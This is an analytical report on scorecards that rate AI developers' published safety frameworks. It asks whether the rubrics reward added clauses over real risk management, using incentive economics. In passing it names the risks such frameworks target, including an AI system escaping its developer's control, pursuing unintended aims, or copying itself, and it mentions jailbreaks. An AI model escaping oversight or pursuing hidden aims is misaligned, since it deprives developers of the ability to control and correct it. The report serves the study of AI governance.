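# Do scorecards of AI developers' safety frameworks reward added clauses over better risk management?

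## What are safety frameworks, and who scores them?

A safety framework is a policy in which a developer of the most capable AI models explains how it identifies, measures and reduces catastrophic risks from those models, and who in the company decides what to do about the risks. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. They mostly cover risks that could cause mass casualties, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or an AI system that escapes its developer's control. Since 2023, several outside groups have scored developers' safety policies against lists of criteria and published the results as scorecards. A developer can raise its score by managing risk better and documenting how, or by adding text to its policy without changing how it manages risk.

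Most frameworks are built around an if-then rule. One example is OpenAI's framework, as excerpted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A model crosses OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 already offered. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and to apply security controls during development. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews and approves the threat models behind the thresholds, but OpenAI's leadership can override the panel. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends that OpenAI remove that power.

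The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from an industry body, divides a framework into five parts: identifying risks, setting thresholds, assessing models against them, mitigating the risks, and governing the whole process. All twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 had safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability, and a procedure for updates. Nine had capability thresholds, eight had conditions for halting development, and seven had a stated intention to test models in a way that brings out their full abilities.

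### From one framework to twelve

METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. By the following summer there were three, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to the first edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

Safety frameworks went from a practice of three companies to an industry norm after the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. The signatories agreed to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without safeguards, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also agreed to explain how outsiders, if any, take part in assessing the risks and the company's adherence to its own framework. The frameworks were due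 at the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

Twelve of the twenty signatories have published a safety framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not published one by December 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. METR counts neither among the twelve. Little had changed by July 2026, when the Future of Life Institute found no published framework at Z.ai (Zhipu's new name), Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, and told Mistral to publish one. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek never signed the commitments.

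Developers also keep revising these documents. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since 2023, five of them from February 2026 or later, so any score applies only to the version assessed at the time.

### The scorers and their readers

The earliest scorecard predates the Seoul commitments. In October 2023 the British government published 42 recommended safety practices, and six developers released their safety policies the same day at the government's request. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* then marked the six policies against the 42 practices. Anthropic came top with 82% and Meta bottom with 48%. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, whose review was led from Cambridge, said they hoped to encourage a "race to the top".

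SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, issued its first ratings in 2024. Its researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues then scored all twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, produces the AI Safety Index. For the fourth edition, published in July 2026, seven experts graded nine developers in six domains, only one of which is about frameworks. The highest overall grade was a C+. AI Lab Watch, a website by Zach Stein-Perlman, who co-wrote the Cambridge-led review, rates what developers do about catastrophic risk more broadly. He last updated it in September 2025.

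Some of these scorecards draw on others, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it looks. FLI takes its framework indicators and some of the underlying evidence from SaferAI, and it uses AI Lab Watch for its record of developers' safety research. The scorecards can also disagree sharply. SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their own exclusive focus on what frameworks commit a developer to. Other scorers also count things like published safety research.

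Stelling and colleagues have in mind several users for the scores, including regulators checking whether a framework meets legal requirements, investors estimating their exposure, businesses that build products on the models, and campaigners looking for gaps to press developers on. They also expect developers to use the scores to decide what to fix. There is limited evidence that any of these groups actually do so. Some developers do at least engage with the scorers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered FLI's 2026 survey, though xAI, which had answered every earlier one, did not.

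### What the law asks

Safety frameworks were voluntary until California enacted SB 53, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which was signed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Its framework requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework covering ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, third-party assessment and the risks from the developer's internal use of its own models. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Failing to follow one's own framework is a violation. Fines run up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue to collect them.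 Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains legally unclear what exactly would count as a breach.

The statute sets the topics but deliberately leaves the standards to the developer. For example, a developer must describe how it "approaches" third-party assessment but need not reach any particular level of it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this design as trusting developers, who hold much of the expertise, to devise their own practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies verify the claims.

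On November 18, 2026, California released recommendations under which the state would set baseline standards itself and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, as announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Newsom had recently signed two related bills, SB 813 on organisations that verify AI systems independently and AB 1405 on a state registry of AI auditors. A few days before the recommendations came out, the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The suit concerns the company's conduct, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

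New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act's framework requirements, in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), repeat California's ten topics almost word for word, except that developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each one. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the state opened registration for developers on November 10 and that fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A week later the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. A similar Illinois law also starts in 2027.

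The European Union's AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and a developer can show that it complies by signing the voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework, and some of the Code's requirements for its contents are stricter than those in the American statutes. One measure that METR quotes requires measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, and the text as adopted lets the European Commission fine their developers from August 2026.

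### Four things a score could measure

Suppose a framework contains the sentence "Independent experts will test each new model before we release it." A scorecard could assess that promise at four levels.

The simplest method is presence scoring, which gives a document points for containing a required element, whether or not the element is well designed or anyone acts on it. Anyone with the document can check for an element in a few minutes. Checking for presence can be very lenient. METR, which tallies elements but awards no points, counts xAI among the nine developers with capability thresholds, and the passage it quotes in support describes thresholds and procedures that "xAI may utilize".

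Quality is whether the testing would control the risk if the developer carried it out as described. The sentence leaves out nearly everything needed to judge this, including who the testers are, whether the developer pays them, how long they get, whether they see the model with its safeguards switched off, and whether any result would stop the release. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria assess presence and not quality. They give the example of a developer that commits to third-party auditing and then picks auditors with too little expertise or independence to provide real assurance. That developer would still score well, and finding the flaw would take internal documents and data on whether the safeguards work.

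A further question is implementation, or whether the developer does what its framework says, such as giving outside experts access to the model before every release. The framework's text can't settle this. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual report of a model's test results, although it had committed in its framework to share such results. Conversely, a developer that tests thoroughly but writes little about it will get a poor mark. Outsiders do have some evidence about implementation. SB 53 requires large developers to state, when they release a new frontier model, how far third-party evaluators were involved. FLI grades external testing before release in a domain that looks at assessments developers have carried out, separately from its grade for frameworks.

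People ultimately care about the resulting safety, meaning whether the testing made a catastrophe less likely. Even good testing, faithfully done, does not guarantee this. The developer may release the model even after testers report a danger. Or the harm may occur while the developer's staff are using the model internally, so a test just before release comes too late. Nobody can measure the resulting safety directly, because such catastrophes are rare or have never happened, and a year without one is weak evidence that anyone prevented it.

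Presence is the easiest of the four levels to check, and usually the easiest for a developer to supply. That makes it vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the observation (named after the British economist Charles Goodhart) that a measure becomes less reliable once people stand to gain by doing well on it. It is also easy to mistake evidence about one level for evidence about another. Stelling and colleagues, though cautious, write that raising the typical framework to the best its peers have already written "could represent a substantial safety improvement", assuming that better frameworks go with lower risk. Their claim depends heavily on that assumption because the scores behind it are for presence. The worry is that regulators, investors and the public will read a score for a document's clauses as a score for the developer's safety, and that developers, knowing this, will add the clauses.

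## What do the scorecards give points for?

Adding a clause raises a developer's score only if the rubric gives points for clauses, and the published rubrics differ a lot in this. One extreme is a yes-or-no tally of what each framework contains. SaferAI uses a much finer scale, on which two frameworks that cover the same topic can score anywhere from 10% to 100%, depending on how specific and firm the text is.

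### The 2023 review and METR's tally

For the Cambridge-led review, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues assembled 15 people with backgrounds in fields such as AI alignment, regulation and forecasting. They checked each policy against 42 practices, giving two points for each practice it met, one for each it maybe met and none for the rest, for a maximum of 84 points. Anthropic (82%) got a B, Google DeepMind and Microsoft (75% each) and OpenAI (74%) got a C, Amazon (58%) got an E and Meta (48%) got an F.

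The reviewers scored how clearly each policy matched the government's text, so a company could lose as many points for misunderstanding the text as for lacking a safeguard. Anthropic lost points mainly on data controls, apparently because it thought the government meant only users' data and so left out how it collects and audits training data. It did particularly well on "responsible capability scaling" because it alone had published a framework. Google DeepMind and OpenAI lost points there because they were still preparing theirs, and Microsoft lost points for referring to OpenAI's unfinished one. Meta's low marks for securing models and preventing misuse are harder to attribute to wording, because Meta favoured releasing its models openly, which makes many of the government's recommended safeguards impossible.

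Some practices did not distinguish between developers. All six met "Conduct research to advance AI safety", which the reviewers suspected the government had worded too broadly. None invited outsiders to assess their training data, and none met the practice on preparing for worst-case misuse, for instance by being ready to withdraw a model quickly.

METR lists nine elements, records which of the twelve frameworks include each one, and quotes the relevant passages. For example, eleven frameworks describe security for model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, and nine state when or how often the developer will test its models. METR warns that the frameworks differ substantially despite their common elements.

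Giving one point for each element in the tally would be pure presence scoring, and it would hide most of those differences. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft would all get full marks, but SaferAI's scores for them range from 18% to 34%.

### How SaferAI scores a framework

Stelling and colleagues take their 65 criteria from an earlier scheme, which SaferAI's chief executive, Siméon Campos, and others adapted from the way industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. The criteria fall into four dimensions, and each dimension supplies a quarter of the total score:

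- Risk identification: which risks the developer tracks, how it looks for new ones, and how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk the developer will accept, and which measurements would show that a model has reached that level.
- Risk treatment: security, safeguards against misuse, measures against losing control of a model, and monitoring of whether all of these still work.
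- Risk governance: who makes decisions, who can challenge them, who audits them, and what the developer tells outsiders.

Each criterion has a weight within its dimension and a checklist of what a framework should contain. The scorers read only the frameworks, not model cards, research papers or anything else a developer has published. SaferAI's first edition did count such documents, and Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for the change. A framework is a lasting commitment, whereas a model card may describe something the developer did once. Counting other documents would also bias the comparison, because large developers publish far more than small ones. Finally, model cards vary in depth even within one company.

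Under this rule, developers can get no credit for safety work they have described elsewhere. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which people probe a model for dangers that nobody has listed in advance, in a 2022 paper. Its framework doesn't commit to doing this, so Anthropic scores 0% on the two criteria that cover it. The scorers argue that they cannot tell whether the 2022 work was a lasting practice or a discontinued experiment. When SaferAI published an earlier round of scores in July 2025, Google DeepMind complained that the ratings left out some of its safety efforts, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). SaferAI had left them out deliberately.

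For each criterion the scorers choose one of seven levels:

| Score | What the framework contains |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention of the criterion |
| 10% | A bare acknowledgement, with almost no detail |
| 25% | Partial treatment, with sparse and underdeveloped detail |
| 50% | Decent information, with important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail, with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail, with attention to unusual cases |
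| 100% | The highest possible standard in every respect |

The steps are finer near the ends of the scale because Stelling and colleagues think distinguishing no mention from a passing mention takes more precision than distinguishing two middling answers. Discretionary language lowers the score, so "we may consider" earns less than "we will". One researcher did the initial scoring for the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency. The totals are weighted averages of these scores.

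From 50% upwards, the level descriptions refer to implementation, although the scorers have seen only a document. At 75%, for instance, "implementation appears thorough". Readers can easily take this literally, as Semafor did when it told its audience that a score of 100% means a developer has implemented its safeguards in an exemplary fashion. These ratings are risky to rely on because readers can confuse a score for a developer's text with a score for its conduct.

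Anthropic scores 34% and OpenAI 33%, well ahead of the rest. G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, is third with 24%. Eight of the twelve developers score 20% or less, with a median of 18%. No developer scores above 50% in any of the four dimensions. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. This makes G42's third place hard to interpret, since the help may have improved how G42 manages risk, or may only have taught it what SaferAI looks for.

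### Why 82% and 34% can both be top scores

Anthropic came first in the 2023 review with 82% and in SaferAI's ratings with 34%. The two scorecards measure policies against very different ideals, so the drop does not mean that Anthropic's policies got worse.

The 2023 reviewers used a list of practices that the government had compiled for AI developers, some of which were broad enough for every developer to meet. Stelling and colleagues call their own criteria an "aspirational benchmark", and do not claim that any developer meets them now or easily could. Even a framework that combined the best text from all twelve developers would score only 51%. In 2023, a policy that maybe met a practice got half marks, whereas SaferAI gives 10% or 25% for a commitment with little detail. The 2023 reviewers also looked at everything the developers had submitted to the government, on topics including security,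 data and safety research, so a developer could make up for a missing framework with strong answers elsewhere. OpenAI got 74% this way before it had published a framework.

So readers can use a percentage from one of these scorecards to rank developers within one edition, with some caution about small gaps, but it doesn't measure what share of good risk management a developer has achieved.

### One criterion worked through

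Before a developer can judge whether its safeguards are good enough, it has to decide how much risk it would accept. SaferAI's criterion 2.1.1.1 covers whether the framework states this "risk tolerance", at least in words, for every type of risk. According to the checklist, the tolerance should be clear and explicit. It could be an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks, a number of deaths for biological weapons, or simply a scenario. These are some of the passages that the scorers assessed:

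| Developer | Text that the scorers treated as a tolerance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Six outcomes to prevent, including "Widespread economic damage to individuals or corporations via scaled long form fraud and scams" | 75% |
| xAI | A death toll above 100, or damage above $1 billion, caused by cyberterrorism or weapons of mass destruction | 50% |
| Anthropic | Keeping risks "below acceptable levels", with capability thresholds as an implicit limit | 25% |
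| Google DeepMind | Capability levels that may pose "heightened risk of severe harm" | 10% |
| Cohere | "No significant regressions" compared with its earlier models | 10% |

Meta never calls its list a risk tolerance, but the scorers gave it the highest mark because it describes what Meta is trying to prevent for each type of risk. They evidently judged the list by its content rather than its wording. Meta fell short of full marks partly because it does not specify how much damage would count as widespread. xAI gives numbers, but only for people misusing its models, and sets no tolerance for losing control of a model.

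Google DeepMind does not define "severe harm". It also sets no acceptance criteria for misalignment risk, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, because it regards its thresholds for that risk as exploratory. The scorers accept that the science is immature, but they point out that Google DeepMind operates with some risk tolerance anyway, so it could publish the one it currently uses. This is a good argument, because a company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk, whether or not it has written that level down.

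These scores seem reasonable as marks for clarity but less convincing as marks for risk management. A tolerance is the most risk a developer would accept, which depends on how likely the harm is as well as how bad. Meta's list doesn't show whether Meta would go ahead with a one-in-ten chance of such an outcome or only with a one-in-a-million chance. Two neighbouring criteria do cover probability, and no developer scores above 10% on either.

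The checklists for those two criteria require a number but set no limit on its size. By SaferAI's weights, a developer with a fully quantified tolerance could gain up to 4.7 percentage points overall, about a quarter of the median framework's score. On a literal reading, it could get those points by announcing that it accepts a 10% chance each year of a million deaths. A separate criterion requires developers to justify any tolerance laxer than those in other industries, but it is worth less than one point, and all twelve already score zero on it.

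With these weights, a single judgement can also affect how companies rank. The criterion in the table makes up about 2.3% of the total score, so the gap between Meta's 75% and Google DeepMind's 10% is worth 1.5 points. In the paper's main results, Meta beats Google DeepMind by one point overall. If the scorers had given both companies the same mark on this criterion, Google DeepMind would probably have ranked higher.

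Small gaps like that one deserve little weight anyway. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people might score the same passage differently, and the scores in their paper are not always consistent. Anthropic's total is 34% in the main text and 35% in an appendix, and G42's commitment to internal audits gets 10%, 25% and 50% in different places.

### Does the rubric count clauses?

SaferAI often gives developers no points for merely mentioning a practice, contrary to the crudest form of the charge against it. METR's tally credits OpenAI, Meta and Amazon with stating when or how often they will test their models, but SaferAI gives all three 0% for evaluation frequency. Amazon promises evaluations "on an ongoing basis", including during training and before deployment, but names no interval. METR also counts xAI among the developers with security measures for model weights. SaferAI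 gives xAI 0% because the company states only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards".

Extra text can even lower a developer's score. OpenAI reserves the right to judge whether its safeguards are adequate partly by what its competitors do. Stelling and colleagues judge this clause on its merits and lower OpenAI's score for it, arguing that developers who all measure themselves against each other could let standards slide together.

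Some criteria would also be hard to satisfy without doing the work. One requires advance evidence that safeguards against misuse will be strong enough. The checklist's example is a developer showing by experiment that a certain amount of training makes its model resist 99.9% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A developer would have to run the experiments or fabricate the results. No developer scores more than 25% on this criterion. By contrast, nine of the twelve score at least 50% for describing how they decide whether to release a model, which requires only a clear account of who decides and on what basis.

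The scorers also publish their reasoning, with quotations, for each of the 780 scores. A developer that thinks it deserves a higher score can point to any passage the scorers misread, and critics can find where the scoring is too generous, which it is in quite a few places.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could score well for having capability thresholds even if it set them too high to catch a dangerous model before release. They present this as a hypothetical, but their results include a similar case. Meta gets 75%, the highest mark of any developer, for its process for dealing with risks that emerge after release. That process starts only once a model can carry out an entire threat scenario from end to end, which the scorers themselves call "a high bar that may miss harmful capabilities at lower levels".

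Scoring for evaluation frequency is strict about detail but has a similar gap. Anthropic gets the only 100% in the results table, because it commits to a new assessment whenever the effective computing power behind a model has grown fourfold, or after six months of accumulated improvements. Naver commits to testing every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold, and gets 90%. Magic, a small developer of coding models, promises quarterly tests and gets 50%. Naver and Magic score lower even though their time intervals are half as long as Anthropic's. The rubric gives points for specifying both a time interval and a growth trigger, but no extra points for a shorter interval. Whether six months is often enough for models that improve this quickly is a question of quality that does not affect the score.

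Amazon's 74% for security measures is the highest of any developer, with Microsoft next at 49%. Amazon devotes nearly three pages to the subject, naming its encryption standards, its access rules and the hardware its models run on. It gets 90% for precision, although the checklist requires measures for each capability threshold and Amazon does not tie its measures to thresholds. The scorers assumed that every measure Amazon lists applies to every model. Amazon gets 50% for evidence that the measures are sufficient, mostly because it uses mathematical proofs to verify critical security software. It scores 0% for outside verification because it has none, but under SaferAI's rules outside verification can only raise the security mark.

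Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses and probably protects its data well, and its specific claims are easier to check than vague ones. But much of the text describes what Amazon does for all its customers and products. A reader learns little about whether these measures would stop a determined government from stealing a model that could help build biological weapons.

Anthropic's 75% for external review raises a similar problem. In the version of the framework that SaferAI scored, Anthropic promises to commission a third-party review roughly once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic wrote its capability report and sent it to the right people, but would not assess whether the report's conclusions were sound. The scorers note this limit and add that Anthropic does not specify what access the reviewer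 will have. Yet their checklist for this criterion includes reviews of the risks and safeguards themselves, as well as of adherence to the framework. Anthropic's commitment leaves out most of this, so 75% looks generous. Amazon gets 50% on the same criterion for hiring outside firms to attack its models, which is useful testing but not an audit.

Perhaps the oddest result is that Cohere, the lowest-scoring developer overall, gets the highest mark, 75%, for setting priorities among risks, because it describes assessing how likely and how severe each potential harm is. Cohere uses that process to concentrate on matters like insecure code and discriminatory outputs, and it explicitly sets aside nuclear risks and models that copy themselves. A sound-looking procedure has led it away from most of the risks that safety frameworks exist to manage. However, the scorers give Cohere only 10% for the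 range of risks it covers, and that criterion carries far more weight than setting priorities.

A few criteria do give points for wording. The "tone from the top" criterion calls for "language that makes clear the company has a strong commitment" to managing risk. xAI gets 50% for it, partly for writing that it "seriously considers safety and security". Another criterion gives extra credit for a separate section on governance. These criteria carry little weight, but so do some that matter more. Tone is worth 0.8 points of the total, while a promise to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference is worth 0.2. No developer has made that promise.

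The penalty for discretionary language is also uneven. OpenAI commits to "halt further development" in certain conditions, while xAI writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". Stelling and colleagues call xAI's version heavily hedged, but in their main text they give both 50%. In one passage, they cite Google DeepMind's statement that its safety measures "may be updated if deemed necessary" as an example of the phrasing that lowers its score. In another, they give the company the top mark for monitoring whether safeguards still work, citing the same words.

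A more general weakness of the scale is that it rewards broad but shallow coverage. A framework that addressed all 65 criteria in the "sparse and underdeveloped" detail of the 25% level would score 25% overall, which is more than most developers score in the main results. Only Anthropic and OpenAI score higher.

So "clause-counting" is too harsh a description of SaferAI's rubric, though not baseless. Above the lowest levels, the rubric gives points mainly for specific and firm text, which is harder to produce than a mention and easier to hold a developer to. But a developer can still be specific and firm about a plan that would not work.

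### The case for scoring documents anyway

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits but defend their criteria, which they chose to cover what they think developers ought to document in public. In their view, a developer that leaves good practices out of its framework deserves its low score, because outsiders then have nothing to hold it to. They regard the legal liability that detailed promises may create as part of what frameworks are for. They set the standard at the level of other dangerous industries because regulators, investors and the public may expect the same assurance from AI developers. Campos told Semafor that the companies at first "weren't even writing down their plans", and that getting them to do so was a big step.

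This defence also applies to the reckless tolerance described above. If a developer announced that it accepted a 10% yearly chance of a million deaths, everyone would know the number and could object to it. A vague promise to avoid "severe harm" is much harder to criticise. Disclosure can therefore deserve a few points even when what it reveals is bad, as long as nobody mistakes the points for approval.

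However, the argument supports low scores better than high ones. All twelve developers score zero on the promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, so a regulator can firmly conclude that none of them has publicly made the promise, whatever they do in practice. Anthropic's 75% for external review shows that it has committed to a regular outside check, but doesn't support an equally firm conclusion about its safety. A reader has to read the published reasoning to learn that the check covers only procedure.

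## Why might a score lead a developer to add clauses instead of managing risk?

Scorers publish grades partly to change what developers do. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung argued that a poor public grade might push a company to improve its framework, and that companies' wish to look like leaders in responsible AI could start a race to the top. Stelling and colleagues share this hope but concede that public scoring may also encourage developers to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation.

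A developer's choice of response depends on what each one requires and what the developer gains from it. Economists studied this kind of problem long before anyone scored AI developers, often using teachers and test scores as their example.

### Paying for the measurable half of a job

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) ask how an employer should pay someone whose job has several parts when the employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Teachers divide their effort between basic skills, which the tests measure, and higher-order thinking, which they don't. Paying for scores may make teachers work harder, but it also shifts their effort towards basic skills.

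In the model, the teacher puts effort into both tasks at a personal cost C, and the employer sees only a noisy measure of the first. The best rate of pay for measured performance is then:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are how much a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer. C₁₂ is how much harder effort on one task makes further effort on the other, while C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task gets harder as effort on it increases. The denominator, which accounts for the noise in the measure (σ²) and the teacher's dislike of risk (r), makes the reward smaller but never changes its sign.

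The top line matters more for scorecards. Suppose the unmeasured task is worth twice as much as the measured one, and C₁₂ is half of C₂₂. The top line is then 1 − 2 × ½ = 0, so the employer should pay nothing for test scores, even if the test measures basic skills perfectly. If the tasks compete more strongly, the best rate is negative.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a similar result for a homeowner hiring a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful, and without care the job is worthless. The best contract pays a flat fee, because any bonus for punctuality would lead the builder to put all their effort into finishing on time. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks.

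Outsiders can measure the text of a safety framework, but much of what matters, such as the testers' skill or the developer's willingness to delay a release, is hard for them to measure. How far the result applies here depends on C₁₂, the term for whether writing clauses takes time and attention away from managing risk. A large developer can hire more policy writers without moving anyone off testing, but its senior managers' attention is limited. C₁₂ could even be negative, if drafting a commitment to outside testing makes the testing easier to organise. Under the formula, the reward for clauses should then be larger, so the model can support either side of the argument about scorecards.

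### When a rubric can reward real work

An outside scorer chooses which evidence to look at, though it doesn't write the developer's contracts. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, work out when that choice can give people a reason to make an honest effort. In their model, a person divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions. An evaluator sees only "features" such as test marks, not the actions themselves, and combines these features into a score that rises with them. The person cares only about the score, and the evaluator knows how effort turns into features.

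Their example is a student with a test and some homework. Studying raises both marks, cheating raises only the test mark, and copying answers from the internet raises only the homework mark. The teacher can find weights that make the student spend all of the effort on studying if:

(study's effect on test ÷ cheating's effect on test) + (study's effect on homework ÷ copying's effect on homework) ≥ 1

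Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 to a student's test mark, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark, and an hour of studying adds 2 to each. Matching an hour of studying would take 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, so the right weights make studying the best choice. If cheating and copying could produce the same marks in less than an hour in total, no choice of weights would make studying the best choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that if any rule that rewards higher features (here, the marks) can bring about a given mix of effort, a weighted sum can too.

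The problem is therefore that SaferAI scores all 65 of its criteria from the same document, not that it uses weighted averages. Suppose carrying out a practice takes twenty times as much effort as writing a clause that describes it. The ratio for each criterion is then 1/20. Weights could favour the practice over drafting only if it raised the score on twenty criteria at once, each of which would otherwise need its own clause, and few practices are likely to do that.

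Drafting alone cannot satisfy some of SaferAI's criteria, such as the one that requires experimental evidence that safeguards will hold. A scorer could also add evidence from outside the framework. Kleinberg and Raghavan make a similar point about restaurants on a review site. An owner can buy fake reviews or pay people to check in, but improving the restaurant increases both reviews and check-ins, so a site that balances the two measures gives owners more reason to improve.

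Kleinberg and Raghavan argue that keeping the rubric secret is not a robust solution, because information leaks and insiders gain an advantage. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends this line of work to people who don't fully understand how an evaluator scores them. SaferAI publishes its weights and suggests an improvement for every score, so developers have little uncertainty about how it scores them. Its suggestions are as useful to a developer looking for the easiest points as to one that wants to manage risk better.

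### How far to trust text that developers can polish

Someone who uses a score, such as an investor, has a different problem. The more weight investors put on a framework's text, the more reason developers have to polish it, and the less it reveals about them. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, describe the data that a decision-maker sees as:

x = η + mβγ

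Here η is what the data would show if nothing depended on it, which is what the decision-maker wants to know. γ is a person's or company's ability to game the measure, m is how easy the measure is to manipulate, and β is the weight the decision-maker puts on the measure.

In the paper's numerical example, η and γ vary equally and independently, and m is 1. A naive decision-maker who ignores manipulation sets the weight β at 1. One who keeps re-estimating it as behaviour changes settles at 0.68. The most accurate policy is to commit to 0.59, although the data produced under that policy would seem to justify 0.74. Near 0.68, lowering the weight slightly has almost no direct effect on accuracy, but it reduces manipulation.

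With these values, Frankel and Kartik's formula for the average squared error is (1 − β)² + β⁴ if the decision-maker corrects for the average amount of gaming. The error is about 0.32 at a weight (β) of 0.68 and 0.29 at 0.59. At the naive weight of 1 it is at least 1, no better than ignoring the data and treating everyone as average, so most of the benefit comes from allowing for manipulation at all.

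In this model, gaming does damage because developers differ in how well they do it. If all developers padded their frameworks equally, readers could subtract the padding. But a developer with a large policy team, or one that a scorer has helped, as SaferAI helped G42, may be better than its competitors at finding ways to gain points.

Frankel and Kartik advise giving less weight to the data that are easiest to manipulate. A scorecard would then give less weight to tone and more to test evidence. However, they treat manipulation as pure waste, and acknowledge that their result could reverse if the decision-maker also wants to encourage higher values of the measure being manipulated. Scorers want to improve frameworks as well as measure them. If better text is valuable in itself, a scorer may be right to reward it more than accurate measurement alone would justify.

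### Scores can mislead without any gaming

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure that the law covers, and only some of them involve anyone trying to beat the measure.

The regressional kind comes from ordinary measurement error. If a score equals true quality plus noise, the developer with the highest score probably had some luck as well as quality. Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI in SaferAI's ratings could easily reflect how the scorers read a few ambiguous passages. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this kind unavoidable for any inexact measure.

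In the extremal kind, a relationship that holds over the usual range breaks down outside it. Every framework that SaferAI scored got between 8% and 34%. Even if higher scores went with better risk management across that range, a framework that scored 80% might merely be a longer document.

The causal kind arises when an intervention changes the relationship that made the measure useful. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a planner uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills, then builds so many that they slow the wind. Something similar may happen to frameworks. A developer that wrote about third-party assessment in 2024 did so by choice, which was some evidence of its priorities. California now requires large developers to cover the topic, so its inclusion is much weaker evidence, even if no developer behaves any worse.

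Adding clauses to raise a score is an adversarial measurement problem, in which someone whose goals differ from the measurer's reacts to the measure. In the standard story, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding them.

If developers with high scores behaved no more safely than the rest, noise alone might explain it. Showing that developers game the scores requires looking at how they change their frameworks once they know what earns points.

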